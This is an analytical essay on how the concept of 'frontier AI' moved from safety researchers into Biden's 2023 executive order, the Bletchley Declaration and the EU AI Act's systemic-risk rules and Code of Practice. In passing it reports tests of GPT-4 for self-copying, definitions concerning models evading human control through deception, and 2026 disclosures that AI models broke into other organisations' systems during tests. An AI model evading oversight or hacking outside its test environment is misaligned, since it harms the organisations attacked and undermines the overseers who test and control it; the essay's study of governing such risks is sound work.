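In October 2023 Jack Stilgoe, an advocate of responsible AI, complained that the British government had let industry set the agenda for its AI summit, and wrote that OpenAI had coined "frontier AI". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches AI risk, asked for a source. He said the first proper definition he could find was in the July paper, whose authors were "predominantly" from outside OpenAI, though he understood that the term was older.

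The evidence Nerlich collected suggests that Stilgoe was wrong about the phrase, which was in print by 2018. OpenAI wasn't the main source of the earlier capability-based definition either. Of the 21 people who wrote the Shevlane paper, ten were at Google DeepMind and two were at OpenAI.

Ó hÉigeartaigh was right about the author list of the July paper. Four of the 24 authors list OpenAI as an affiliation, and a fifth worked on the paper as a contractor for the company. Three more came from Google DeepMind and Microsoft. OpenAI had a larger role than these numbers suggest, because Leung and Cullen O'Keefe, two of the three authors credited with the writing, both worked there, and the company published the paper on its own website at the same time.

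It seems that OpenAI staff helped write the danger-based definition but that the company did not coin the term. An OpenAI document from between 2019 and 2023 that used "frontier AI" in this sense would support Stilgoe, and Nerlich's search would not have found it. But Stilgoe's complaint about influence doesn't really depend on who used the words first, because a company can benefit from a definition that other people wrote.

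### The alternatives

The best-known alternative was "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which usually means a system that equals or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Some developers say they are trying to build AGI, and LawAI sees a democratic benefit in a term the public can use to debate that goal. But experts disagree about what would count as AGI, and to many officials it sounds like science fiction. Whether a model counts as AGI is also a poor guide to how dangerous it is, because a model might help someone make a pathogen long before it could match people at everything else. Ben Garfinkel, a co-author of the May paper, is wary of the term partly because it suggests a single threshold at which the risk becomes catastrophic.

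"Foundation model" had the advantage that European legislators were already using it, but it covers weak models as well as strong ones. Adding "highly capable" partly solves this, and Microsoft had used the longer phrase in a policy document in May 2023. LawAI thinks such terms suit policy debates better than AGI does, since examples already exist and the terms allow for any level of future capability. "Highly capable foundation model" is perhaps the strongest alternative. It would have given legislators most of the July definition without a new and contested name, but "highly capable" would have remained just as vague, and the phrase doesn't mention public safety.

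Anderljung and colleagues avoided the term "general-purpose AI" because the draft EU AI Act already gave it a legal meaning. The term also describes breadth more than strength. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) treats frontier models as a special type of general-purpose model, a status that depends on what other models exist at the time. In 2025, some commenters on a draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) were still confused about how frontier AI, foundation models and AGI differed.

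The term "dual-use foundation model" came slightly later, in President Biden's executive order of October 2023. "Dual-use" is an export-control term for goods with both civilian and military uses. The order's definition, which *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* compares with several others, requires broad training data and at least tens of billions of parameters. The model must also perform very well at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it does. This test is stricter than the July paper's "could", and safeguards against misuse don't exempt a model. But applying it still takes a good deal of judgement, and a company needs to know before training whether it has to report. The order therefore used a compute threshold for the reporting duty until the Commerce Department could write its own technical conditions.

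## How the definition reached the 2023 executive order and the Bletchley summit

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an order that required developers of the largest AI models to report to the government. Two days later, at Bletchley Park in England, representatives of 28 countries and the European Union agreed a declaration on the risks of "frontier" AI. Both texts use the language of AI safety researchers, and the order's wording is close in places to that of a July 2023 paper by Anderljung and colleagues, which defined frontier AI by the dangers it might pose. In Kingdon's terms, a problem, some proposals and a political opportunity had come together within eleven months of ChatGPT's release.

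### Alarm without an accident

ChatGPT was an unusual focusing event because it involved no disaster, such as deaths or a bank failure, and ministers and senators could try it for themselves. OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023. Before that release, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit led by the former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano, tested GPT-4 for loss-of-control risk by checking whether it could copy itself and acquire resources. ARC found it ineffective at this.

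Eight days later the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a moratorium if they refused. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Elon Musk. No leading laboratory paused, and no government imposed a moratorium. The letter's less famous requests included a dedicated regulator, outside audits, watermarks on AI output and tracking of large pools of computing power. The executive order later included versions of the last two.

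On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio signed again, along with Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement described how bad the outcome could be but did not identify a cause, a responsible party or a remedy. It was therefore hardly a problem definition, which probably made it easier to sign. Officials who found it persuasive still had to look elsewhere for a policy proposal.

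### Proposals within reach

Several proposals were available by the summer. In May, Shevlane and colleagues explained how developers could test models for dangerous capabilities. In July, Anderljung and colleagues proposed combining such tests with reporting duties and, for the riskiest work, licences.

The idea of licensing AI predated ChatGPT. Anderljung and colleagues cite a poll from January 2022 in which 52 per cent supported a regulator that would approve certain AI systems in advance, much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. A survey in April 2023 found 70 per cent support. Their paper also quotes Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, who wanted "a licensing regime" covering models and the computing power behind them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed licences at a Senate hearing on 16 May.

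The July definition appeared more than seven months after ChatGPT. On dates alone, this seems closer to Hemesath and Wenzelburger's account, in which governments under pressure adopt something improvised, than to Kingdon's, in which specialists refine a proposal for years. But the tools that the definition brought together were older than the definition, so the case doesn't fully fit either account.

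Anderljung and colleagues wrote mainly with the United States in mind. They thought governments could start working on standards and reporting immediately, but should wait for evidence of large-scale danger before requiring licences.

### Politicians with their own reasons

In Britain, Rishi Sunak's government funded its Foundation Model Taskforce in April. He announced the summit in June, and a few days later told London Tech Week that he wanted Britain to be the geographical home of global AI safety regulation. Britain had left the European Union and had no AI Act of its own, but it could host a meeting. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) invoked Alan Turing and Bletchley's wartime codebreakers, and promised to seize the technology's opportunities and keep people safe.

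The White House wanted something quicker than legislation, so on 21 July 2023 it secured voluntary commitments from seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The companies agreed that, before release, models more powerful than those then available would be tested for biological and cyber risks, bias, and the ability to copy themselves. They also agreed to protect the weights of unreleased models.

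In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework that included a licensing body for advanced models. Congress did not enact it, so an executive order was the strongest instrument Biden had.

### Who carried the ideas

Some of the policy entrepreneurs had several roles at once. Bengio signed both public statements and, as Making Science Public noted, joined the British taskforce. He also reviewed the government's discussion paper for the summit, as did Christiano and Sara Hooker, who co-wrote the July paper. But the panel also included Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for doubting claims about extreme risk, and the reviewers only commented on a text others had written.

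In Washington, much of the press coverage concerned Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy (2022) recommended $2,869,940 for one year's cohort of technology policy fellows. This is probably the $2.9 million that the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* describes as seed funding for the Horizon Institute for Public Service. According to the Chronicle of Philanthropy, Horizon trains fellows and helps them find one- or two-year placements in Senate offices, federal departments and think tanks. Most fellows have a background in AI or biotechnology.

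Fortune (2023), citing a Politico investigation, reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy was paying more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks, and called this influence covert. That word seems too strong for the programme as a whole, since Open Philanthropy had named its first 15 fellows on its website. But a voter who called a senator's office would have had no reason to know who was paying the senator's AI adviser.

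A second route was through universities. Matheny had founded Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021. He then worked in the White House until June 2022. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) shows, from records released under freedom-of-information law, that he brought in Ben Buchanan from CSET and that Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, with the government reimbursing the university. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic.

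Buchanan, who later became the White House's special adviser on AI, told the *Examiner* that he had broken no law or ethics rule and had taken direction only from Biden and his senior staff. He added that President Trump had used the same hiring law. The *Examiner* concedes that donors often fund people who already agree with them. Its main example of Buchanan's influence is controls on chip exports to China, which are a different policy from reporting duties for frontier models.

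RAND had a closer link to the order's text. In September 2024 Ted Cruz (2024), the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Matheny, by then RAND's head, demanding details. Citing Politico, Cruz claimed that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, especially for section 4, which contains the reporting duty. He also said the order adopted all six recommendations that a RAND official, Jeff Alstott, had made to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023. Open Philanthropy had given RAND $16 million that year, and Matheny was one of five members of the trust that oversees Anthropic.

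Cruz says RAND replied that it had supplied initial recommendations for some provisions. RAND told Fox News that Matheny himself had "no role" in crafting the order, but neither reply rules out drafting by his staff. Cruz's letter is partisan, treats AI safety as a cover for censorship, and relies on Politico for its most important claim. Still, even by RAND's account, it had some part in the text.

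British reporters raised similar questions. Byline Times (2023) reported that Christiano, then on the taskforce, had been a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy when it gave $30 million in 2017 to OpenAI, where he then worked. The technology department did not answer when the newspaper asked whether he still had a financial interest in OpenAI. *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023), a dossier by the campaign group The Citizens, noted that another Sunak appointee was on sabbatical from Entrepreneur First, a company in which two founders of DeepMind had invested.

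ACOBA's *Business Appointment Application* (2025) records that Sunak sought official advice in 2025 on a paid post at Anthropic. This was two years after the summit, so it is poor evidence of his motives in 2023.

This coverage is good evidence of access, but much weaker evidence that the money changed anybody's opinion. It can't show which words came from whom, and the texts are more useful for that.

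### What the order copied

*Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), the full text of the order, fills 36 pages and defines 33 terms. Most of the language it shares with the July paper is in its definition of "dual-use foundation model". The Bletchley Declaration covers similar dangers more loosely.

| | Anderljung and colleagues, July 2023 | Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 |
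|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | A non-expert could design and make new biological or chemical weapons | Non-experts could more easily design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Special concern about biotechnology |
| Cyberattacks | Unprecedented offensive capabilities | Powerful attacks through automated discovery of software flaws | Special concern about cybersecurity |
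| Control | "Evading human control through means of deception and obfuscation" | "evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
| Disinformation | Persuasive material tailored to individuals | Absent from the definition | A risk that frontier AI may amplify |
| Developers' duties | Reporting, safety standards and possibly licences | Reporting | Encouragement to be transparent |

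The match on control is the strongest, because "through means of deception" is a clumsy phrase that two drafters are unlikely to have chosen independently. The cyber item is also close, since the order and a footnote about automation in the July paper both contain the phrase "vulnerability discovery and exploitation". The opening of the order's definition, about models trained on broad data with self-supervision, is weaker evidence because both texts could have taken it from Stanford's 2021 definition of a foundation model.

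The government added nuclear and radiological weapons to the definition and left out disinformation, though the order mentions it elsewhere as a harm. It also set a stricter test than the July paper's "could". But the reporting duty applied to companies that were developing, or intended to develop, "potential" dual-use models, so companies still had to report on the basis of a forecast.

Companies had to tell the Commerce Department what they were training, how they protected it from theft, who held the weights, and how the model performed in red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave. Until the standards institute NIST wrote guidance, companies had to include any tests they had run on biological weapons, software flaws, the use of software tools to influence events, and self-replication. That interim list looks more like the companies' commitments to the White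 House than like the July paper. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report those clusters.

For most models, the duty applied above 10^26 operations of training compute, the threshold suggested in the July paper. The order set a lower threshold, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The lower threshold could cover some of the narrow systems that Anderljung and colleagues had left to other laws.

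The order created no licences, and its reporting duty gave no official the power to block a release. It roughly adopted the measures that the July paper described as suitable for immediate use, so it diluted the paper's proposals less than it appears to. It departed further from the paper in its legal basis. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial supply for national defence, which made a public-safety duty depend on a national-security power.

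Much of the order beyond the dual-use clause has no parallel in the July paper. The order's eight principles cover collective bargaining, discrimination in housing and hiring, privacy, consumer protection, and dominant firms' control of chips and data. To someone who had worried about biased hiring software since 2016, the dual-use clause was a small part of a long document.

### What changed at Bletchley

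A week before the summit, the British government published a discussion paper, *Frontier AI: capabilities and risks* (2023). In September the government had defined frontier AI using the danger clause from the July authors' blog post. The discussion paper dropped that clause and defined frontier AI as general-purpose models that are good at many different tasks and that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". This wording resembled that of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, but added "match or" so that more than one company could qualify.

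The paper's introduction gives no reason for this. The government may have wanted a definition that officials could apply without first agreeing on which models were dangerous. The paper discusses severe risks at length but acknowledges that some experts think some of them are overstated. It names loss of trust in AI as the "overarching risk", because distrust could deny people the technology's benefits. American agencies had made much the same argument in the documents Schiff studied.

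Sunak wanted stronger language in the declaration. *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) reported on 19 October that he was pressing other governments to accept that AI could cause "catastrophic harm". He largely succeeded, as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) refers to "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm". China was among the countries that agreed to it.

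The declaration defines frontier models by capability, as the discussion paper does, but adds "relevant specific narrow AI" that could cause harm. This reverses both main choices in the July definition, because the declaration covers general models even if they aren't dangerous and also includes some narrow ones. It keeps one of the July arguments almost unchanged, which is that these capabilities are hard to predict because developers don't fully understand them.

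The declaration calls fairness, privacy, bias and human rights "critically important" before it discusses frontier AI. Its duties are soft. Developers have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but governments only "encourage" them to be open about their plans, and each country may follow its own legal framework. A separate UK government text from the second day, *Safety Testing* (2023), involved ten companies and a smaller group of governments that did not include China.

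Leslie, Ashurst and colleagues found that the results of that autumn's initiatives fell far short of the talk of a turning point in history. They asked who sets the agenda for frontier AI and who stands to gain from it, questions that testing before release does not answer. Their criticism is fair if one expected binding rules, but Bletchley did a good deal to spread the term "frontier AI". The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) gives the safe development of frontier AI as the reason for meeting, so dozens of foreign ministries had to work with the phrase.

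### Would governments have acted anyway?

A simpler explanation is that governments acted because of ChatGPT and used whatever vocabulary was available. Much of the evidence fits this explanation. Sunak had announced both the taskforce and the summit before the July paper appeared. Biden's order builds on earlier federal work, including the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* from October 2022 and NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* from January 2023. Security officials had worried about biological weapons and cyberattacks for decades, and "dual-use" is their term. Even without the safety researchers, there would probably have been an executive order on AI, and perhaps an international meeting.

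The item on evading human control is harder to explain this way. Schiff did not find loss of control among the problems in earlier federal documents, and ChatGPT had given officials no obvious reason to add it. Yet the executive order described it in nearly the same words as a paper published less than four months earlier. An older government text with the same phrase would undo the argument that the phrase came from the paper. One person may also have supplied the phrase to both documents, in which case the order did not take it from the paper, but that person most likely belonged to the same circle of researchers.

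The vocabulary was also "nearest" because its proponents had published it with proposals attached, and their colleagues and sympathetic funders already had people in the offices where officials were drafting. This fits Kingdon's model of successful policy entrepreneurs. On this evidence, the proponents had a modest influence on the decision to act and a larger one on what the government counted as dangerous, though the latter was confined to a few clauses.

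### A window too small for its load

Anton Leicht, a policy specialist at the think tank KIRA, thinks safety advocates asked for too much during this period. In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (2024), he reviewed two years in which they had used the policy window to seek binding rules for systems that did not yet exist. He doubted that this work had made comprehensive safety legislation by 2028 much more likely.

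Part of Leicht's case is about credibility. To justify strict rules early, advocates had to describe vivid dangers, and busy officials remembered the dangers without the caveats. For example, some decision-makers became more alarmed about pathogens than the evidence warranted, and when studies suggested that the models of the day gave limited help, the people who had warned them lost standing. Those findings applied to the models of 2024. The warning could still prove right for better models, but the damage to trust would already have happened.

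He also argues that early rules immediately create paperwork and discourage newcomers, while nobody can see the disasters they prevent. Opponents then organise and stay organised for the next bill. Because of their alliances, European advocates who wanted rules for general-purpose models ended up defending the whole AI Act and facing all its opponents.

Leicht would have used the window to build institutions such as the AI safety institutes, which gained expertise and met less resistance than regulation did. This is partly persuasive, but the British institute grew out of a taskforce that had adopted "frontier AI" in its name, and the American one was set up in the context of Biden's order, a weakness that Leicht acknowledges. Governments might not have founded either body without the alarming problem definition that he thinks advocates pressed too hard.

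Leicht was right that the 2023 order was in danger. He published on 3 December 2024, and an order in the Federal Register (2025) the following month describes the 2023 order as revoked. His advice to hold back assumes that AI risks will grow fairly smoothly, and that smaller accidents along the way will create new opportunities for policy. He accepts that people who expect sudden jumps have less reason to agree. If 2023 was the only chance, he writes, the advocates should arguably have asked for more.

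## How systemic risk entered the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act was already in force when President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. It sets duties for developers of the most capable AI models, and it calls the danger these models pose "systemic risk". The bill that the European Commission proposed in April 2021 had no category for systemic risk or for general-purpose models.

The European Commission's 2021 bill regulated uses of AI. According to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an analysis of the deal that lawmakers reached in December 2023, the Commission wanted to ban some uses, set strict rules for high-risk ones and ask for transparency in certain others. To answer critics who feared overregulation, it estimated that only 5 to 15 per cent of applications would count as high-risk. Most duties fell on the company that supplied the finished AI system, much as product-safety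 law puts them on a manufacturer. A company that supplied a pre-trained model was only expected to cooperate. The Commission was thinking mostly of narrow models, such as those that classify images or text.

### From uses to models

National governments, which negotiate EU laws in the Council, were the first to take up general-purpose AI. The Slovenian presidency of the Council explicitly excluded it from the bill. The French presidency then added a title extending some of the high-risk duties to general-purpose systems in high-risk settings. On 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the governments agreed a common position under the Czech presidency. They left the details to a later implementing act because they increasingly disagreed about general-purpose AI. A developer could still avoid the duties by forbidding high-risk uses in its terms.

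*General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) notes that ChatGPT's popularity surprised EU legislators. The European Parliament had moved more slowly than the Council and had not yet fixed its position, so it could still respond. The text it adopted on 14 June 2023 put duties directly on developers of foundation models. With help from independent experts, they would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. Developers of generative models would also have to publish summaries of the copyrighted data they had used.

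These duties applied to weak foundation models as well as strong ones. Parliament adopted them a month before Anderljung and colleagues published their definition of frontier AI, so it can't have based them on that definition.

The Parliament, the Council and the Commission then negotiated a joint text. One of the most contentious and heavily lobbied questions was whether to regulate the developers of foundation models at all. The political agreement of 8 December 2023 combined much of the Parliament's substance with the Council's structure. It sorted general-purpose models into two tiers, with basic duties for all and further duties for those with systemic risk.

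Negotiators took up a compute threshold late in the talks and considered figures between 10^21 and 10^26 FLOP before settling on 10^25. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* traces the idea to the Centre for the Governance of AI and to the July 2023 paper, which had suggested 10^26.

In Kingdon's model, advocates usually wait for a policy window. In Brussels the window was already open when the definition of the problem changed, because an AI bill was halfway through the legislature. Advocates only had to persuade the EU to add a chapter to it. This is probably one reason the EU got a statute while Biden had to rely on an executive order.

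Experts disagree about how far the new chapter departs from the 2021 design. CERRE (2025) calls the compute thresholds a significant shift away from a law that treated all technologies alike and took context into account. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* argues that there is no real break, because systemic risks by their nature aren't confined to one use. The Act still matches duties to risk, but for these models it locates the risk in the model itself, before anyone has chosen a use for it, as AI safety researchers had already done.

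### How a model qualifies

Under the definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a model must be general-purpose and have "high-impact capabilities" to meet the legal test for systemic risk. A model has high-impact capabilities if it is at least as capable as the most advanced general-purpose models. The British government had also used the Act's phrase "match or exceed the capabilities" in its definition of frontier AI, published six weeks before the December deal.

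Systemic risk has its own definition, in three parts:

- The risk must be specific to those high-impact capabilities.
- It must have a significant impact on the Union market, either because the models reach so many people or because of negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- It must be able to spread at scale across the value chain, from the model to the products that other companies build on it.

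The European Commission's *Article 51* page gives two ways for a model to be classified as having systemic risk. The first is to have high-impact capabilities, as shown by technical tools such as benchmarks. The law presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The second is for the Commission to decide, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact. The criteria in Prighter's *Annex XIII* include the number of parameters, the data, the training compute and the kinds of input and output. The European Commission's *Recital 111* also mentions the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use, so a small model can qualify if enough businesses depend on it.

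Suppose a company plans a training run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Under *Article 52*, it must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that the run will pass the threshold. In the same notice, it may argue that the model exceptionally presents no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the model stays classified as having systemic risk. If the Commission has designated a model by decision, the company can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date.

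Heim (2024), in *(Training) Compute Thresholds*, takes the word "presumed" as a sign that compute isn't the only measure of risk. The right to rebut the presumption resembles a procedure in the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large technology firms. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* suggests that lawmakers included this right because they knew little about the risks that only the most capable models pose.

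Article 51 seems to classify any model with high-impact capabilities as a model with systemic risk, even if its safeguards are near-perfect. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reads the Act as a whole and concludes that the model must also pose a systemic risk as Article 3 defines it. On this reading, the Act combines the two definitions that competed in 2023. A model must be highly capable relative to other models, which was the Frontier Model Forum's test, but it can still be excluded if it does not pose the danger that concerned Anderljung and colleagues.

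The requirement that a model be general-purpose also leaves a gap. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) concerns a biological model that meets many of the criteria associated with systemic risk, but the Act is ambiguous about whether a model that doesn't work mainly with human language can be "general-purpose". Biden's order had dealt with this by setting a separate, lower threshold for models trained on biological sequences.

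### What the developer must do

Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from some of these duties unless the model has systemic risk.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* lists the additional duties for models with systemic risk. The provider must evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (red-teaming). It must assess and mitigate systemic risks at the level of the Union, report serious incidents to the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises these models), and protect both the model and its physical infrastructure from cyberattack.

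The July 2023 paper also included testing, security and reporting to government. The licences it proposed for the riskiest work are not in the Act. A company has to tell the Commission about its model but does not need permission to release it.

### Three meanings of systemic risk

In finance, systemic risk concerns the connections between institutions. Kaufman and Scott, whom Hacker and colleagues quote, define it as the risk of breakdowns in an entire system "as opposed to breakdowns in individual parts or components". Even a large loss at one bank does not create a systemic risk if it stays within that bank. In the bank runs of the 1930s, however, the failure of local banks set off failures elsewhere. The term entered policy with the Lamfalussy Report of 1990 and became central to EU financial law after the crisis of 2008.

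The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, made the term much broader. Its duties on systemic risk apply only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The law doesn't define systemic risk but lists four kinds: illegal content, harm to fundamental rights, harm to elections and public debate, and a fourth group that includes gender-based violence and harm to public health or minors. A harm qualifies largely because a huge platform can spread it quickly and widely, even if it wouldn't bring down a system.

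The AI Act added a third condition to the definition of systemic risk, which is that the risk must be "specific to" the most advanced capabilities. Hacker and colleagues consider three readings of this phrase. If the kind of risk had to be unique to the most advanced models, almost nothing would qualify, because older models can also help with cyberattacks or disinformation. If the capability only had to be present in advanced models, ordinary text generation would count, and large-scale discrimination could be a systemic risk. They would prefer this broader reading, but they conclude that the law supports a middle one, on which a risk is systemic if its level is significantly higher in the most advanced models than in others.

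Under the middle reading, the bias in the model that marks down job applicants from one ethnic group isn't a systemic risk if an older, cheaper model marks them down just as often, even if half the employers in Europe use the newer one. A financial regulator might well disagree, since a single flaw in a component that everyone shares is a classic source of systemic failure.

The AI Act also compares models with "the most advanced" ones, so an older model can drop out of the category as better ones appear, even if people use it exactly as before. Under the DSA, a platform with 45 million users keeps its duties however advanced its rivals become. This is one reason Hacker and colleagues think the DSA identifies systemic risk better. They also criticise the AI Act's reference to the Union market, which fits discrimination or environmental damage poorly, though they argue that courts could read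 "market" broadly enough to include fundamental rights.

### The Code of Practice and its four risks

The Act left much of the detail to a code of practice, which providers can follow to show they comply. The Commission had often used codes in digital policy, for instance where member states were reluctant to harmonise their laws. CMPF, a research centre on media pluralism, describes how a voluntary code on disinformation later became a formal code of conduct under the Digital Services Act.

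The text published with the deal listed many risks for the drafters to choose from. One recital mentioned major accidents, disruption of important sectors, damage to democratic processes, and illegal, false or discriminatory content. It also referred to international concern about weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and models that copy themselves or train other models.

The list of systemic risks was still unsettled when *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed experts about possible safeguards. The study sorted the Act's systemic risks into four categories: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, threats to public health and safety (including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones), and harmful bias and discrimination.

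The Code of July 2025 also specifies four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination is no longer a category, and loss of control now has its own. Hacker and colleagues report considerable tension during the drafting between people who wanted to concentrate on extreme risks and people who wanted equal attention for fundamental rights. The second group pointed to harms that were more likely to happen soon, but including them would have made providers' costs harder to predict.

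Hacker and colleagues call the outcome a compromise, because the Code still names fundamental rights among the types of risk that providers must consider when they look for further systemic risks. The compromise seems lopsided, since every signatory must deal with the four specified risks but must deal with discrimination only if its own search identifies it. Karathanasis, in *Fitting "Systemic Risks" into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP*, asks whether providers will exploit the ambiguity of terms such as "high-impact" and "significant impact".

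### Who supplied the label and who supplied the content

Legislators almost certainly supplied the term "systemic risk". The Act's two-tier structure follows the Digital Services Act (DSA), which already imposed general duties on all platforms and heavier duties concerning systemic risk on the largest. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* suggests that time pressure, the loud debate about existential risk and the resemblance to content moderation all contributed to the choice.

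The content has more mixed origins. Article 3's references to health, safety and fundamental rights resemble the Parliament's list of June 2023, so legislators contributed more than a name. Safety researchers contributed the compute threshold. The Code's four risks also match, item by item, the dangerous capabilities that Anderljung and colleagues listed in July 2023, although the Code adds radiological and nuclear weapons, as Biden's order did, and widens disinformation to manipulation.

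This match is weaker evidence than the shared phrase about evading control in Biden's order, because only the subjects are the same, not the wording. By 2025 the same dangers had appeared in government texts and developers' safety policies, and the Code's drafters could have taken them from any of these. Manipulation also overlaps with risks covered by the DSA. Still, a fairly small research community had grouped these four dangers together before the Act had a category for them. The idea that researchers supplied the content and legislators the label fits the Code well but is too simple for the Act.

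Critics have good grounds for calling "systemic risk" a misnomer. If one person uses one model to make a pathogen, the result may be catastrophic, but no failure has spread from one AI system to another. Hacker and colleagues cite earlier work by Keller and colleagues and by Kutterer, who find that the label reflects precaution under uncertainty more than any identified threat to a system's stability. Meanwhile, risks that do arise from connections can be missed, such as when many firms use models that fail in the same way at the same time.

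One practical argument for the term is that it made agreement easier. "Systemic risk" was already in EU law, and using it committed nobody to a view on whether AI might cause human extinction. A legislator worried about elections and one worried about pathogens could both vote for it. No negotiator's account in the literature cited here confirms that negotiators chose the term for this reason. But the explanation fits the pattern Weiss described, in which a law passes without agreement on the problem and the dispute resumes during implementation, as it did when experts drafted the Code.

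To keep the benefit with fewer drawbacks, Hacker and colleagues propose that the Act define systemic risk broadly and set separate criteria for which models carry the extra duties. These criteria could be compute, benchmarks or company size. Lawmakers could then exempt small firms or concentrate on the most likely sources of harm without implying that other models cannot pose a systemic risk.

### Enforcement since August 2026

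The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Until then it depended on companies to cooperate voluntarily. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, while Anthropic had not offered access to its Mythos model after four or five meetings. Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested Mythos, even though Britain had no comparable law.

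On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to demand information and access to models, require safeguards, and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. It can also make a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But the Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes technical dialogue with companies as the "first tool of choice", and reports that most relevant providers have signed the Code. Companies that build on a model can complain about its developer through a channel announced in the Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), but the channel isn't open to others, such as a rejected job applicant.

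The new powers took effect just after OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Both companies had told the Commission before they told the public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. In late August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, it asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. It also sent requests to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

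In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-ins. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, citing Bloomberg's unnamed sources, reported that formal investigations of the two companies might open in December or January. The Commission said it had so far sent only requests for information and was assessing the replies. Yoshua Bengio sits on the scientific panel that advises the AI Office, so at least one prominent safety researcher now has a formal role in applying the law.

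Any such case would raise the question of whether the Act covers a model still in testing. Some lawyers think it doesn't, and Article 3 excludes models that developers use for research before putting them on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* accepted that the rules don't apply during testing, but argued that they do once a model gets out of its test environment and affects the EU market. Article 55 gives this argument some support, since it requires providers to assess risks from a model's development as well as its use. But Article 55 applies only to general-purpose models, and the Act's definition of those leaves out any model that falls under the research exception.

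## Training-compute thresholds as a way to carry a definition between laws

In 2023 nobody could reliably tell before training a model whether it would be dangerous, so a law that applies during training needs a measurable proxy for danger. Anderljung and colleagues list several options in an appendix to their July 2023 paper. The simplest is to cover any foundation model trained with more than a fixed amount of computation, such as 10^26 FLOP, though they make no "definite recommendation". That October, President Biden's executive order used the same number to decide which developers had to report to the government.

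### Where the two numbers came from

The appendix first uses 10^26 as a possible trigger, above which a model might be dangerous. A page later it uses the same number as a possible exemption, so that small and academic developers below it could be certain that the rules didn't apply to them. The second use assumes less, only that models below the line are very unlikely to be dangerous.

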